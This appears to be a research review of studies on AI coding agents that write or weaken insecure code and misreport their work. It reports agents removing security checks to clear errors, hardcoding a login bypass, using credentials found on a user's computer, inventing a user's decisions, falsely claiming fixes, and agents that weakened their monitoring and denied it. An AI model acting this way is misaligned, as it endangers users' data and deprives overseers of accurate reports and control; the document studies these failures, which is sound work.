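On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of reviews and attributed their choice to existing code in 76.5% of explanations. The last column covers a larger set of runs, in which two models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, judged the agents' final messages. Two further agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, warned the user in 5.9% and 0% of cases. The agents therefore almost never disclosed these flaws, although a simple question would often have revealed them.

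The high recognition rate is strong evidence that ignorance wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't show that the agents noticed the flaws while writing the code. Asking a model about bugs leads it to look for them, and the original task didn't ask. If an agent noticed the flaw only when asked, it had nothing to disclose in its closing message.

### Whether the explanation gives the real cause

The 76.5% figure is weaker evidence about why the agents wrote insecure code. They gave their explanations afterwards, with the whole session still available, including the flawed code they had read. Like an outsider with the same record, they could have inferred that they had copied the flawed code, without any access to the process that generated what they wrote.

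Sun and colleagues also asked agents for explanations only when the surrounding code was insecure and the new code was flawed, so they did not measure how often agents would cite existing code that had not affected what they wrote.

The experiment itself is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the surrounding code and the rate of secure solutions changed with it. This shows that existing code influenced the agents on average, whatever they said about it, but it can't confirm the explanation for any one program. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time when the surrounding code was secure and 58% when it was insecure, so roughly one in six of its failures alongside insecure code would probably have happened anyway.

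Sun and colleagues conclude that agents can put consistency with a project ahead of security. The agents' explanation that they followed the existing code doesn't establish this, even if it is true, because an agent that copied a pattern without checking it would say the same. When the surrounding code was secure, copying made the new code safer, which fits this second reading. Leaving out the checks also didn't help the agents produce working code, since a version with them would have compiled too.

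### Instructions that put convenience or speed first

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents that run into difficulty reinterpret or discount safety rules they still know, to keep a task moving. If this applied to code security, an explicit demand for convenience or speed should readily make agents drop protections.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, put such demands into an agent's standing instructions. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. For a login system, they told the agent in one version of the instructions to write service-account passwords directly into the code to make testing easier, and in the other not to. For a payment system, they told it in one version to save time by relying on a stored login result, and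 in the other to check the login again before sensitive operations. Another pair of instructions set useful data against users' privacy.

Each run consisted of 12 requests in random order, and each condition had ten runs. In some conditions, comments in the code urged the agent to break its instructions. One friendly comment claimed that most teams had stopped repeating the login check because it added about 150 milliseconds. Another, presented as a security review, forbade passwords in the source code.

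The agents drifted mostly towards security. When their instructions favoured convenience and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the instructions increasingly often as the run went on. In the payment system, GPT-5 mini was breaking its time-saving instruction in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed theirs. No model drifted much when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured convenience or speed.

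Privacy was an exception. After reading comments about the value of detailed data, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported user records without anonymising them, against its instructions. It disclosed this in its messages to the user.

Drifting towards security is not always good. A developer may have a sound reason to use fixed passwords in a test system, and Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit the code could invent security concerns to override legitimate instructions.

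The measurements are also rough. They relied on a text search to check whether the agent had obeyed, and in the login system the search counted any code without the supplied passwords as a violation. Some agents broke the convenience instruction there even without hostile comments. A second check by another model found no sign that they had planned to, so these violations may have been unintentional.

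These results are evidence against the idea that agents generally value convenience or speed above security. But the instructions and comments named the protection and made the choice obvious, whereas the C/C++ tasks never mentioned security. The codebases were also small, and none of the protections stopped the code from running. An agent might behave differently if its program kept failing until it removed a check.

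### Working features that reopened old vulnerabilities

Vibe coding means describing software to an agent and accepting the result with little review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks to test how secure such software is. They took open-source Python projects with known vulnerabilities that had since been fixed. For each fix, they restored the version before it, deleted the affected feature and had a model write a request for the feature that did not mention security. The agent then had to implement the feature from that request.

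The researchers tested the result with the project's functional tests and with security tests based on the original fix. The developers' repaired code passes both, so every task has a secure, working solution.

The researchers ran four models in each of three agent frameworks. SWE-agent, an open-source framework, produced the most working solutions when it ran Claude 4 Sonnet. Of those solutions, 57.0% worked but only 11.8% both worked and were secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure. Across all 12 combinations of model and framework, the share of solutions that worked and were secure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

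In one task, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the code that keeps users logged in to a website. The new code stored a maximum session age and read each session's start time, but never compared the two, so sessions never expired. Users could log in and use the site as normal, but a thief with a copy of a months-old login cookie could use the site too.

These rates don't apply to ordinary programming, because the researchers selected features that human developers had already got wrong. The models also date from 2025. Every agent had received a general instruction to follow best security practice, so the low scores are not due to a lack of reminders.

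Zhao and colleagues then tried stronger guidance on SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one version, the agent had to choose the most relevant weaknesses from a long list before writing code. In another, they told it which type of weakness the task would test.

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
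| Agent first names the likely risks | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the tested risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

When the agent had to name the risks first, it produced five more solutions that were both working and secure, but 13 fewer working solutions overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and neglected ordinary requirements or unusual cases.

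The agent often wrote insecure code even after naming the relevant risk. It had identified about 56% of the relevant weakness types in advance for solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with about 67% for solutions that worked and were secure. However, it chose about seven types per task when there was usually only one to find, so some of its correct choices may have been luck. A type such as "improper access control" is also broad, so an agent can know that it applies without spotting the particular case it has to handle.

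A newer model showed a similar loss of functionality, though its code was much more secure to begin with. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. A prompt that stressed security raised the share of secure solutions from 87.1% to 91.2%, but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

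### Guards that were present but incomplete

An audit in *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the protections in agents' failed programs were present but incomplete. If the agents had deliberately given up security for something else, one would expect the protections to be missing.

The benchmark has 307 tasks, each a plain-language description with no existing code, and pairs functional tests with security tests. The researchers examined 60 failures, half from models that answered directly and half from coding agents. Of ten security failures that involved handling input, nine had some kind of guard, such as a check on the input's type, a limit on its length or a list of forbidden text. The guards looked reasonable but did not stop the attack being tested. Two failures involving dangerous functions also had protection, but in the wrong part of the program.

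A guard against path traversal can be incomplete. In this attack, a user reaches files outside the permitted area by requesting a file name that contains `../`, which means "go up one folder". A program might reject any name containing those characters but accept an encoded version and decode it later, so the attack tests in the ETH Zurich study included encoded names.

A guard of this kind is evidence against a deliberate choice to sacrifice security, because the model wrote extra code to protect the program and often needed only a little more to finish the protection. The failure may instead come from a gap in the model's knowledge of a particular attack or from incomplete reasoning about the protection. The audit can't distinguish these causes, and its most relevant finding rests on ten cases. But it shows that insecure code is weak evidence that an agent chose something else over security.

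The agents' own testing did not close these gaps. Patir and colleagues found that agents wrote their own tests and stopped once these passed. An agent that overlooked encoded file names when writing the guard would probably overlook them in the test too. The agents mostly used their extra attempts to fix problems such as missing packages or servers that would not start.

The results also depended heavily on the agent framework used to run the model. With GPT-5.4, Codex produced code that was both correct and secure in 24.3% of Python tasks, compared with 9.5% for OpenHands. The agents had no existing project or ready-made tests to work with, so they may do better in ordinary development.

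### How functional tests can penalise protection

The tests may account for some of the loss of functionality when agents write more secure code. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave agents and models a list of security requirements relevant to each task before they wrote any code. The lists came from a database Farinha had built, and they did not reveal what the tests would check.

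On 59 Python tasks from *DUALGAUGE*, the share of programs from Claude Code that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that passed both rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The large gain in security suggests that the model could already write many of these protections but failed to infer that the task required them. Farinha calls this a specification failure, as opposed to a capability failure, where the model can't write the protection.

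Farinha also used BaxBench, a set of web backend tasks with functional tests and real attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one solution to each of 28 tasks under three conditions.

| Added to the task | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 17 |
| Security requirements from the database | 21 | 18 |
| The weaknesses that the tests would check | 27 | 23 |

With the requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had passed without them. Two of these failures were ordinary programming errors. In the other four, the code was stricter than the functional test allowed:

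- It refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied.
- It required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test used `pass1`.
- It rejected a request that didn't state what type of content it contained.
- It rejected a request that contained an unexpected field.

The unexpected field came up in a login task. According to the specification, a login request contains an email address and a password. The functional test reused the data from registration, which also included the user's name. The stricter program returned an error because of this extra field, so it failed the test. One of the security tests needed to log in the same way, so it ended without a result. The benchmark therefore recorded that the program didn't work and that its security couldn't be assessed. The version without the extra check passed the functional test, and none of the attacks on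 it succeeded.

A functional test like this penalises secure code because its sample data breaks a rule that a careful program might enforce. The person who wrote `pass1` probably just wanted a convenient example, but a program that requires at least eight characters must reject it. The task didn't specify which passwords the program should accept, so the model couldn't have predicted that enforcing a common security rule would count as a fault.

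It is not always clear whether a failed test is the fault of the test or the program. In the *DUALGAUGE* tasks, 17 of the 23 programs that newly passed every security test failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed seven of these failures to a security rule that the test wasn't written to handle. A published standard supported the program in only one of the seven, and the other six rules were defensible but optional. Farinha made these judgements alone, after seeing the results, and was evaluating his own tool.

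The last row of the BaxBench table shows that security can improve without a loss of functionality. When the prompt named the exact weaknesses under test, the model produced one more working solution than it had with no guidance, and six more that were both working and secure. A general list of requirements led it to add many protections, some of which clashed with the test data, while the more specific prompt led it to add fewer.

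Farinha's audit logs show that the model received no information from the tests, so test results could not have led it to loosen its code. A coding agent that could run the login test would get an error caused by its own check, and could clear the error by deleting the line that rejects unexpected fields. Removing that protection would help get the code running, but Farinha did not test how often agents would do this.

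## Incidents and audits of deployed software

A real case fully demonstrates the behavior in the title question only if it meets four conditions: an AI wrote the code, the code weakened a security guarantee, the assistant made the change because of an error or other obstacle, and it did not tell the user. Confirming the last two usually requires a record of the session, which few cases have.

### A suggestion to turn off certificate checks

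Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, describes a small case in *Are insecure code completions a vulnerability?* (2026), from when he was trying a plugin for PyCharm, JetBrains's Python editor. The plugin runs a model on the programmer's own computer and suggests whole lines that the programmer can accept with Tab.

Larson typed a line that imports urllib3, the connection library behind Requests, and then the letter `u`. The plugin suggested this:

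`urllib3.disable_warnings(urllib3.exceptions.InsecureRequestWarning)`

The line silences urllib3's warning about unverified requests. Larson rejected it and began to set up a connection manager. The plugin then suggested the option `cert_reqs='CERT_NONE'`, which turns off certificate verification. A programmer who accepted both suggestions would have a program that could connect to an impostor server without warning.

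No error prompted either suggestion, since the program was one line long and had not run. The model may have completed a pattern common in its training code, though Larson did not investigate the cause. He could see both suggestions before deciding whether to accept them, but they came with no explanation, and a programmer who didn't know what `CERT_NONE` means could easily have accepted them.

JetBrains told Larson that this was not a "direct security vulnerability", and he agreed. The company still asked him not to publicise it and referred him to its policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. He waited 90 days and heard nothing substantive from the developers. When he tried a newer version of the plugin, it made the same two suggestions. Larson doesn't think this kind of problem belongs in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but he points out that companies are less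 likely to prioritise a bug report that has no security label.

### Databases open to any visitor

The CVE list has an entry for Lovable, a platform where users describe an application and an AI builds it. Many Lovable applications keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database that the code in a visitor's browser contacts directly, using a key that is public by design. The main protection is row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. An application without these rules still works normally for honest users.

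Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes finding one such application in March 2025. By changing a query, Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to check the home pages of 1,645 projects on Lovable's showcase site and found 303 inadequately protected database addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. Both worked at Replit, which makes a competing product, but a Palantir engineer independently found and publicised the same problem.

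Lovable later added a security scanner. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a project had any access rules, not whether they were correct. In May, Palmer returned to the first application and found that its rules restricted logged-in users but not requests sent without a login. Palmer could still read the data and could also add a record marked as paid without paying.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the entry as disputed. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This is an argument about who is to blame, but a table of customers' phone numbers plainly needs access rules regardless of who should write them.

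A similar gap exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The security company Wiz explains in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had no row-level security, so its public key opened the whole database. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

Neither exposure is known to have started with an error. Palmer hypothesized that many Lovable users did not understand the access rules or know their data was exposed. If so, the platform had not made the risk clear to them, but none of these accounts includes the messages the AI sent while building the applications.

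### How one audit chose and checked 200 applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited a random sample of 200 deployed web applications, whereas individual exposures come to light because somebody looked for them. The researchers searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for traces left by Lovable and Claude Code, and found 74,800 projects. Removing those that were very small, very large or poorly documented left 38,078. They kept the 9,041 in which an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. Almost all were web applications, and 984 of these were running on the public internet. The 200 were drawn from these 984.

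Two AI agents, each using two different sets of security instructions, audited every application. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 findings, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged the duplicates and kept only flaws that AI commits had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, reducing the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each remaining candidate and confirmed the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

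The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), with a median of six flaws among those 182. They rated about two thirds of the flaws as critical or high in severity. Broken access control, where users can reach data or functions they shouldn't, affected 64% of applications. Authentication failures affected 51.5%, and cryptographic failures affected 36.5%.

Two outside reviewers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the audit reports and found nothing that the audit had missed. One of the two auditing agents, Claude Code, had also written many of the applications. This could have distorted the results, but the other agent and the human reviews reduce that risk.

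### Missing, unfinished and disabled checks

Two researchers read the code, its comments and its commit history to find out how each flaw arose, and sorted the flaws into eight groups.

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that the request left unstated | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
| The design suited a demonstration, not real use | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
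| A protection covered some parts of the code but not others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| A fix for an error weakened a protection | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| The application relied on a security step left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| Code marked as temporary or unfinished went live | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
| The code relied on an invented technical detail | 13 (1.1%) | Not given |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

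More than half of the flaws therefore arose because the agent never wrote a check, not because it removed one to make the program run.

Several of the smaller groups contain stubs and fallbacks. One application's login page looked up the user's email address and logged the person in without checking the password. The code had a comment about adding the check once the database had a password field, but nobody added it. Another application had a function named `encrypt`, with the comment "for demo", that only converted login tokens to base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse. People who read the source code can learn of both weaknesses from the comments, but many users of these tools don't read it.

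In a third application, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The call failed, but the surrounding error handling let the program keep running and store secrets without effective encryption, so the mistake went unnoticed. Deng and colleagues point out that developers usually notice invented functions because the program breaks.

### Errors fixed by weakening a protection

The 100 flaws in the fourth row match the title question most closely. In one application, logins through Supabase were failing. The agent got around the error by adding a second login route with a username and password written into the code, which let anyone who found them log in. In other cases, an operation was blocked or the browser blocked requests from one site to another, and the agent loosened the rule responsible.

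The 8.4% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers had no session logs, so they inferred the sequence of error and fix from commits and comments. If an agent met an error and removed a check within a single commit, without commenting on it, the flaw would probably have been put in another group. Other flaws may have been wrongly included, because a commit described as a fix may weaken a protection for an unrelated reason.

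Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would make the same mistakes again. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same functionality without mentioning the security requirement. They ran each task three times in each of eight set-ups, which varied the model, the prompt or the agent's security instructions. The flaw reappeared in 434 of the 1,680 runs (25.8%).

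The flaws that had come from fixing an error returned most often. With a short prompt and GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, they came back in 13 of 27 runs, compared with 54 of 210 for all flaws. When the prompt added that the code should be ready for production, the count fell to 7 of 27. Both counts cover only nine flaws. The researchers also did not run the same tasks without the error, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the task.

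Across all 70 flaws, the production-ready wording cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, and security instructions for the agent cut it to 11.9%. A more detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. Asking the agent to review its changes barely changed the rate (23.8%).

In 90 of the 434 replay runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk at some point, often leaving a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Some of these weakenings were therefore disclosed, but Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the warnings were in messages to the user. They found no explicit acknowledgement in the other 344 runs, so a clear warning to the user is unlikely in those.

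### What users reported about coding agents

User complaints can supply some details missing from the code, such as the error that came first and what the agent said afterwards. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and requests) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547. The researchers also screened 68,816 academic papers and kept 185 that described failures of code-writing models.

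They used both collections to build a list of 33 risks in seven groups, covering areas such as system safety, security and privacy, and honesty towards the user. The table shows the most common categories and those most relevant here. One incident can appear in several rows.

| Category | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | Deleting data, code or files without permission | 134 |
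| Authorization bypass | Getting around access limits | 100 |
| Deception | Claiming an action with no evidence of having done it | 86 |
| Fabrication | Producing false evidence, such as a fake log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 |
| Insecure practices | Writing code that works but breaks basic security rules | 41 |
| Evasive repair | Hiding an error or failing test instead of fixing its cause | 13 |

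Al Hasan and Biswas use words like "deception" to describe how the agent's output appeared, and make no claim about intent. More than 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, the tasks where it is most likely to run into errors.

Evasive repair is the category closest to weakening security to make code run. In one incident, a user asked Claude Code to resolve type mismatches, errors that occur when code receives a different kind of data than it expects. The agent disabled the validation logic that was causing trouble by commenting it out, and left notes to finish the work later. Afterwards, it admitted to "taking shortcuts by commenting out code". The admission is weak evidence of why it made the edits, but the evidence of the error and the disabled code doesn't depend on it.

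It is less clear whether this incident weakened security. Al Hasan and Biswas call the disabled code "security logic" in one place and "broken validation logic" in another. Validation can block an attacker's input or just catch a badly formatted date. The other evasive repairs may have been unrelated to security too, since the category includes any hidden error. The count could also be too low, because the researchers listed a broader tendency to take shortcuts around errors and failing tests as a contributing factor in 122 incidents.

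An obstacle can also lead an agent to endanger security without weakening the program. One user asked for help with part of an application that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's computer for login credentials, found some in a private settings file and used them in a command, which exposed them to outside logs. In another incident, an agent called its code production-ready although it had 16 serious flaws that could let attackers run their own database commands, but nothing suggests that an error led to those flaws.

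Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One agent changed a configuration file after its user had told it not to modify existing code. When the user objected, the agent said it had reversed the change, but it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, and that one had falsely denied doing so.

### The cases against the four conditions

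None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions. The login bypass and the disabled validation come closest.

| Case | AI wrote the code | Guarantee weakened | Error prompted it | User not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCharm suggestions | Yes, but Larson rejected them | Only if accepted | No | Code visible, risk unexplained |
| Lovable applications | Yes, for the most part | Yes | No evidence | Messages not available |
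| Moltbook | Yes, according to its creator | Yes | No evidence | Messages not available |
| Login bypass in the audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging by the project's history | Messages not available |
| Disabled validation in Claude Code | Yes | Depends on what it protected | Yes | Apparently not until later |
| "Production-ready" database code | Yes | Yes | No evidence | Yes |

The gaps are mostly due to missing records. Deng and colleagues had the code but not the conversations, and Al Hasan and Biswas had users' accounts but usually not the full sessions. Users are also unlikely to complain about a weakening that wasn't disclosed, because they may never learn of it.

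### No rate and no human comparison

Cases alone can't show how often assistants weaken security to clear an error, because researchers would also need to know how many errors agents encountered and how many they fixed safely. Al Hasan and Biswas collected only failures and warn that their counts don't measure how likely failure is on any type of task. The audit's 8.4% is a share of flaws, not of repairs. Large samples of sessions and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) come closer to providing a rate.

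We also can't tell from these cases whether human programmers would have done better. The audit had no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's general figures beside their own but warn against comparing them directly. The two sets of figures cover different software and come from different detection methods. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of applications, and the audit found it in 64%. Human developers also had high rates of misuse in the studies from before AI.

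Even a better comparison with human-written code would depend on who wrote that code. An experienced developer might have written the access rules that a Lovable application lacked. Many users of these tools have little programming experience, and some would have published nothing without an AI.

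## Records of real use: do agents' reports match their work?

Unlike most incident accounts, logs of ordinary coding sessions include the user's request, the agent's actions, and the agent's description of those actions afterwards. Researchers can compare the descriptions with the actions across enough sessions to estimate how often they disagree.

Many of these logs come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a growing public collection of sessions from developers who installed a recording tool and agreed to publish the recordings. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. These developers are early adopters working on open-source software, so their sessions may not resemble those inside companies.

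In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its output on about half of all prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Researchers could use these objections to find false reports.

### What users complained about in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, drawn from an early release of SWE-chat and from chat histories that other developers had saved in public projects. The researchers counted a breakdown between developer and agent only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat.

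GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible breakdowns with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quotations did not support, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining breakdowns and judged 93% genuine.

An episode could have several labels. The most common was breaking an explicit instruction, which applied to 38.33% of episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstated the status of its own work, applied to 22.58%. In one such episode, a user asked the agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

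The 22.58% is a share of the 16,118 problem episodes, not of all sessions. That is about 3,640 episodes, which would affect fewer than 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different session.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents didn't necessarily misreport their work more often, because the number of breakdowns per user message fell over the same period. Faulty code made up a shrinking share, which left a larger share for other kinds of breakdown. The command-line sessions also came mostly from the later months, and inaccurate self-reporting was more common among breakdowns with command-line agents (26.66%) than with agents built into an editor (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

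This method misses problems that users fixed without comment. It also can't detect false reports that users believed, so it is a poor way to find cases where an agent weakened security without saying so.

### What the false claims were about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the misreporting in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or unsupported by the agent's own records. They started with 1,221 of the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues identified, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They could classify 339 claims by comparing them with the session's records.

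| Type of unfaithful claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the changes had not reached the pull request that the user meant |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about why an audio player was silent, presented as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Production "deployed and healthy", when the health check was for an older version |

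A few claims fit more than one type. The percentages cover only mistakes that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so the mix may differ among mistakes that nobody caught.

In the paper's main example, an agent wrongly claimed to have fixed a user's server. The server was failing because its database tables did not exist, so the agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them. It reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected, and found that it threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

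The agent had made the edit it described but was wrong about the edit's effect, which is typical of the largest group. In 110 of the claims, the agent had left out part of the required work. In 71, the code did not behave as promised under some condition. In another 56, the agent had treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole feature worked. For instance, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

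Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have accurately reported that the plugin had started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet checked it in the real program. The user would then have known both the test result and what remained uncertain.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of cases took much longer. In the slowest tenth, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the pauses between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so they leave out most of the user's reading and checking.

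Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the software, which was often still broken, rather than the false report.

### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions to estimate how common unfaithful claims are without relying on complaints. They took one work report from each session where possible, and had 435 after removing those that were out of scope or impossible to classify. One researcher compared each report with the log of the work that preceded it, and another checked the judgements.

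They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Sixty-two reports had exactly one, and 100 had two or more.

This is the best available evidence that work reports are often wrong, but the 37.24% includes every report with at least one wrong claim, whether the error was a miscounted file or a fix that never reached production. The 409 reports later used to test a detector contained 2,356 claims that the researchers could confirm or refute, or nearly six per report. The true share of reports with errors could be higher, because the researchers lacked the evidence to check some claims and may have overlooked others. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

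The detector, FaithDetector, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the log of the work that preceded it, the detector picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the log. Its instructions draw on the four types of unfaithful claim. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
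|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 accounts for both missed claims and false alarms, and gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. In one, an agent had reported that installing a package created a certain file, as the installation command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

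The scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share some errors, and they have not tested the detector on private company projects. A more basic limit is that FaithDetector starts from the claims in an agent's report. If the agent turns off a security check and doesn't mention it, the detector may have no claim to examine.

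### Descriptions of pull requests

When an agent submits a pull request, it usually writes a description of the change for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared these descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%).

They calculated a similarity score for each pull request:

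`s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t`

Here `s_s` measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, and `s_f` measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. `s_t` measures whether the description's wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A pull request that scored below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by hand. The largest group, at 45.4%, described changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. This is the only category in these studies that directly counts omissions, but the researchers did not report how many of the missing changes affected security.

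Some of the mismatches may be unfinished drafts rather than false reports. GitHub Copilot had the highest mismatch rate, at 8.7%, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of its mismatched pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes and to watch for placeholder text such as "I'm starting to work on it".

### Why one study found 1.7% and another 37%

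The two figures differ by a factor of about 22, mostly because they measure different things.

A pull request description mainly covers what changed in the code. A work report may also include claims about tests, deployments, causes and whether a feature now works, and each can be wrong.

Gong and colleagues also set a higher threshold for counting a mismatch. They treated partial mismatches as matches when calculating the 1.7%, whereas a report in the random sample counted if it made even one unsupported claim.

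Finally, the automatic score compares only surface features. It can detect that a description mentions tests when no test file changed, but not whether a fix works. The database repair described earlier would probably have passed, since the agent did edit the code it said it had. The score also missed about 45% of the clear mismatches among 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand. These misses alone can't explain a 22-fold difference, but they suggest that the true rate is somewhat above 1.7%, even by this strict definition.

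Gong and colleagues tried another automatic method, which compared the meaning of text and code. It flagged 60% of the pull requests, but only about 8% of its flags on the labelled set were correct, so they rejected it.

The threshold can make a large difference even within SWE-chat. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce looked for "overselling", where an agent's messages would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe rating. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

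A case counted as severe only if it had serious consequences or involved blatant misconduct. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. Another agent listed a menu link as "verified working" without being able to see the page, which oversold its work but did not count as severe. Many of the claims in the random sample of reports would probably fall below this threshold too.

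| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Misstated status of the work | Problems that users raised | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Gong and colleagues | Serious mismatch by an automatic score | Pull requests | 1.7% |

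### How closely people review agents' changes

An inaccurate report does less harm if somebody checks the code before it goes into use. Reviewers seem to take more care with pull requests that openly concern security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 of these among more than 33,000 pull requests by agents, or about 4%. Maintainers took longer to review them than other agent pull requests and accepted a smaller share. Most of the security pull requests did not fix a vulnerability. More often, they added tests, documentation, safer configuration or better error handling.

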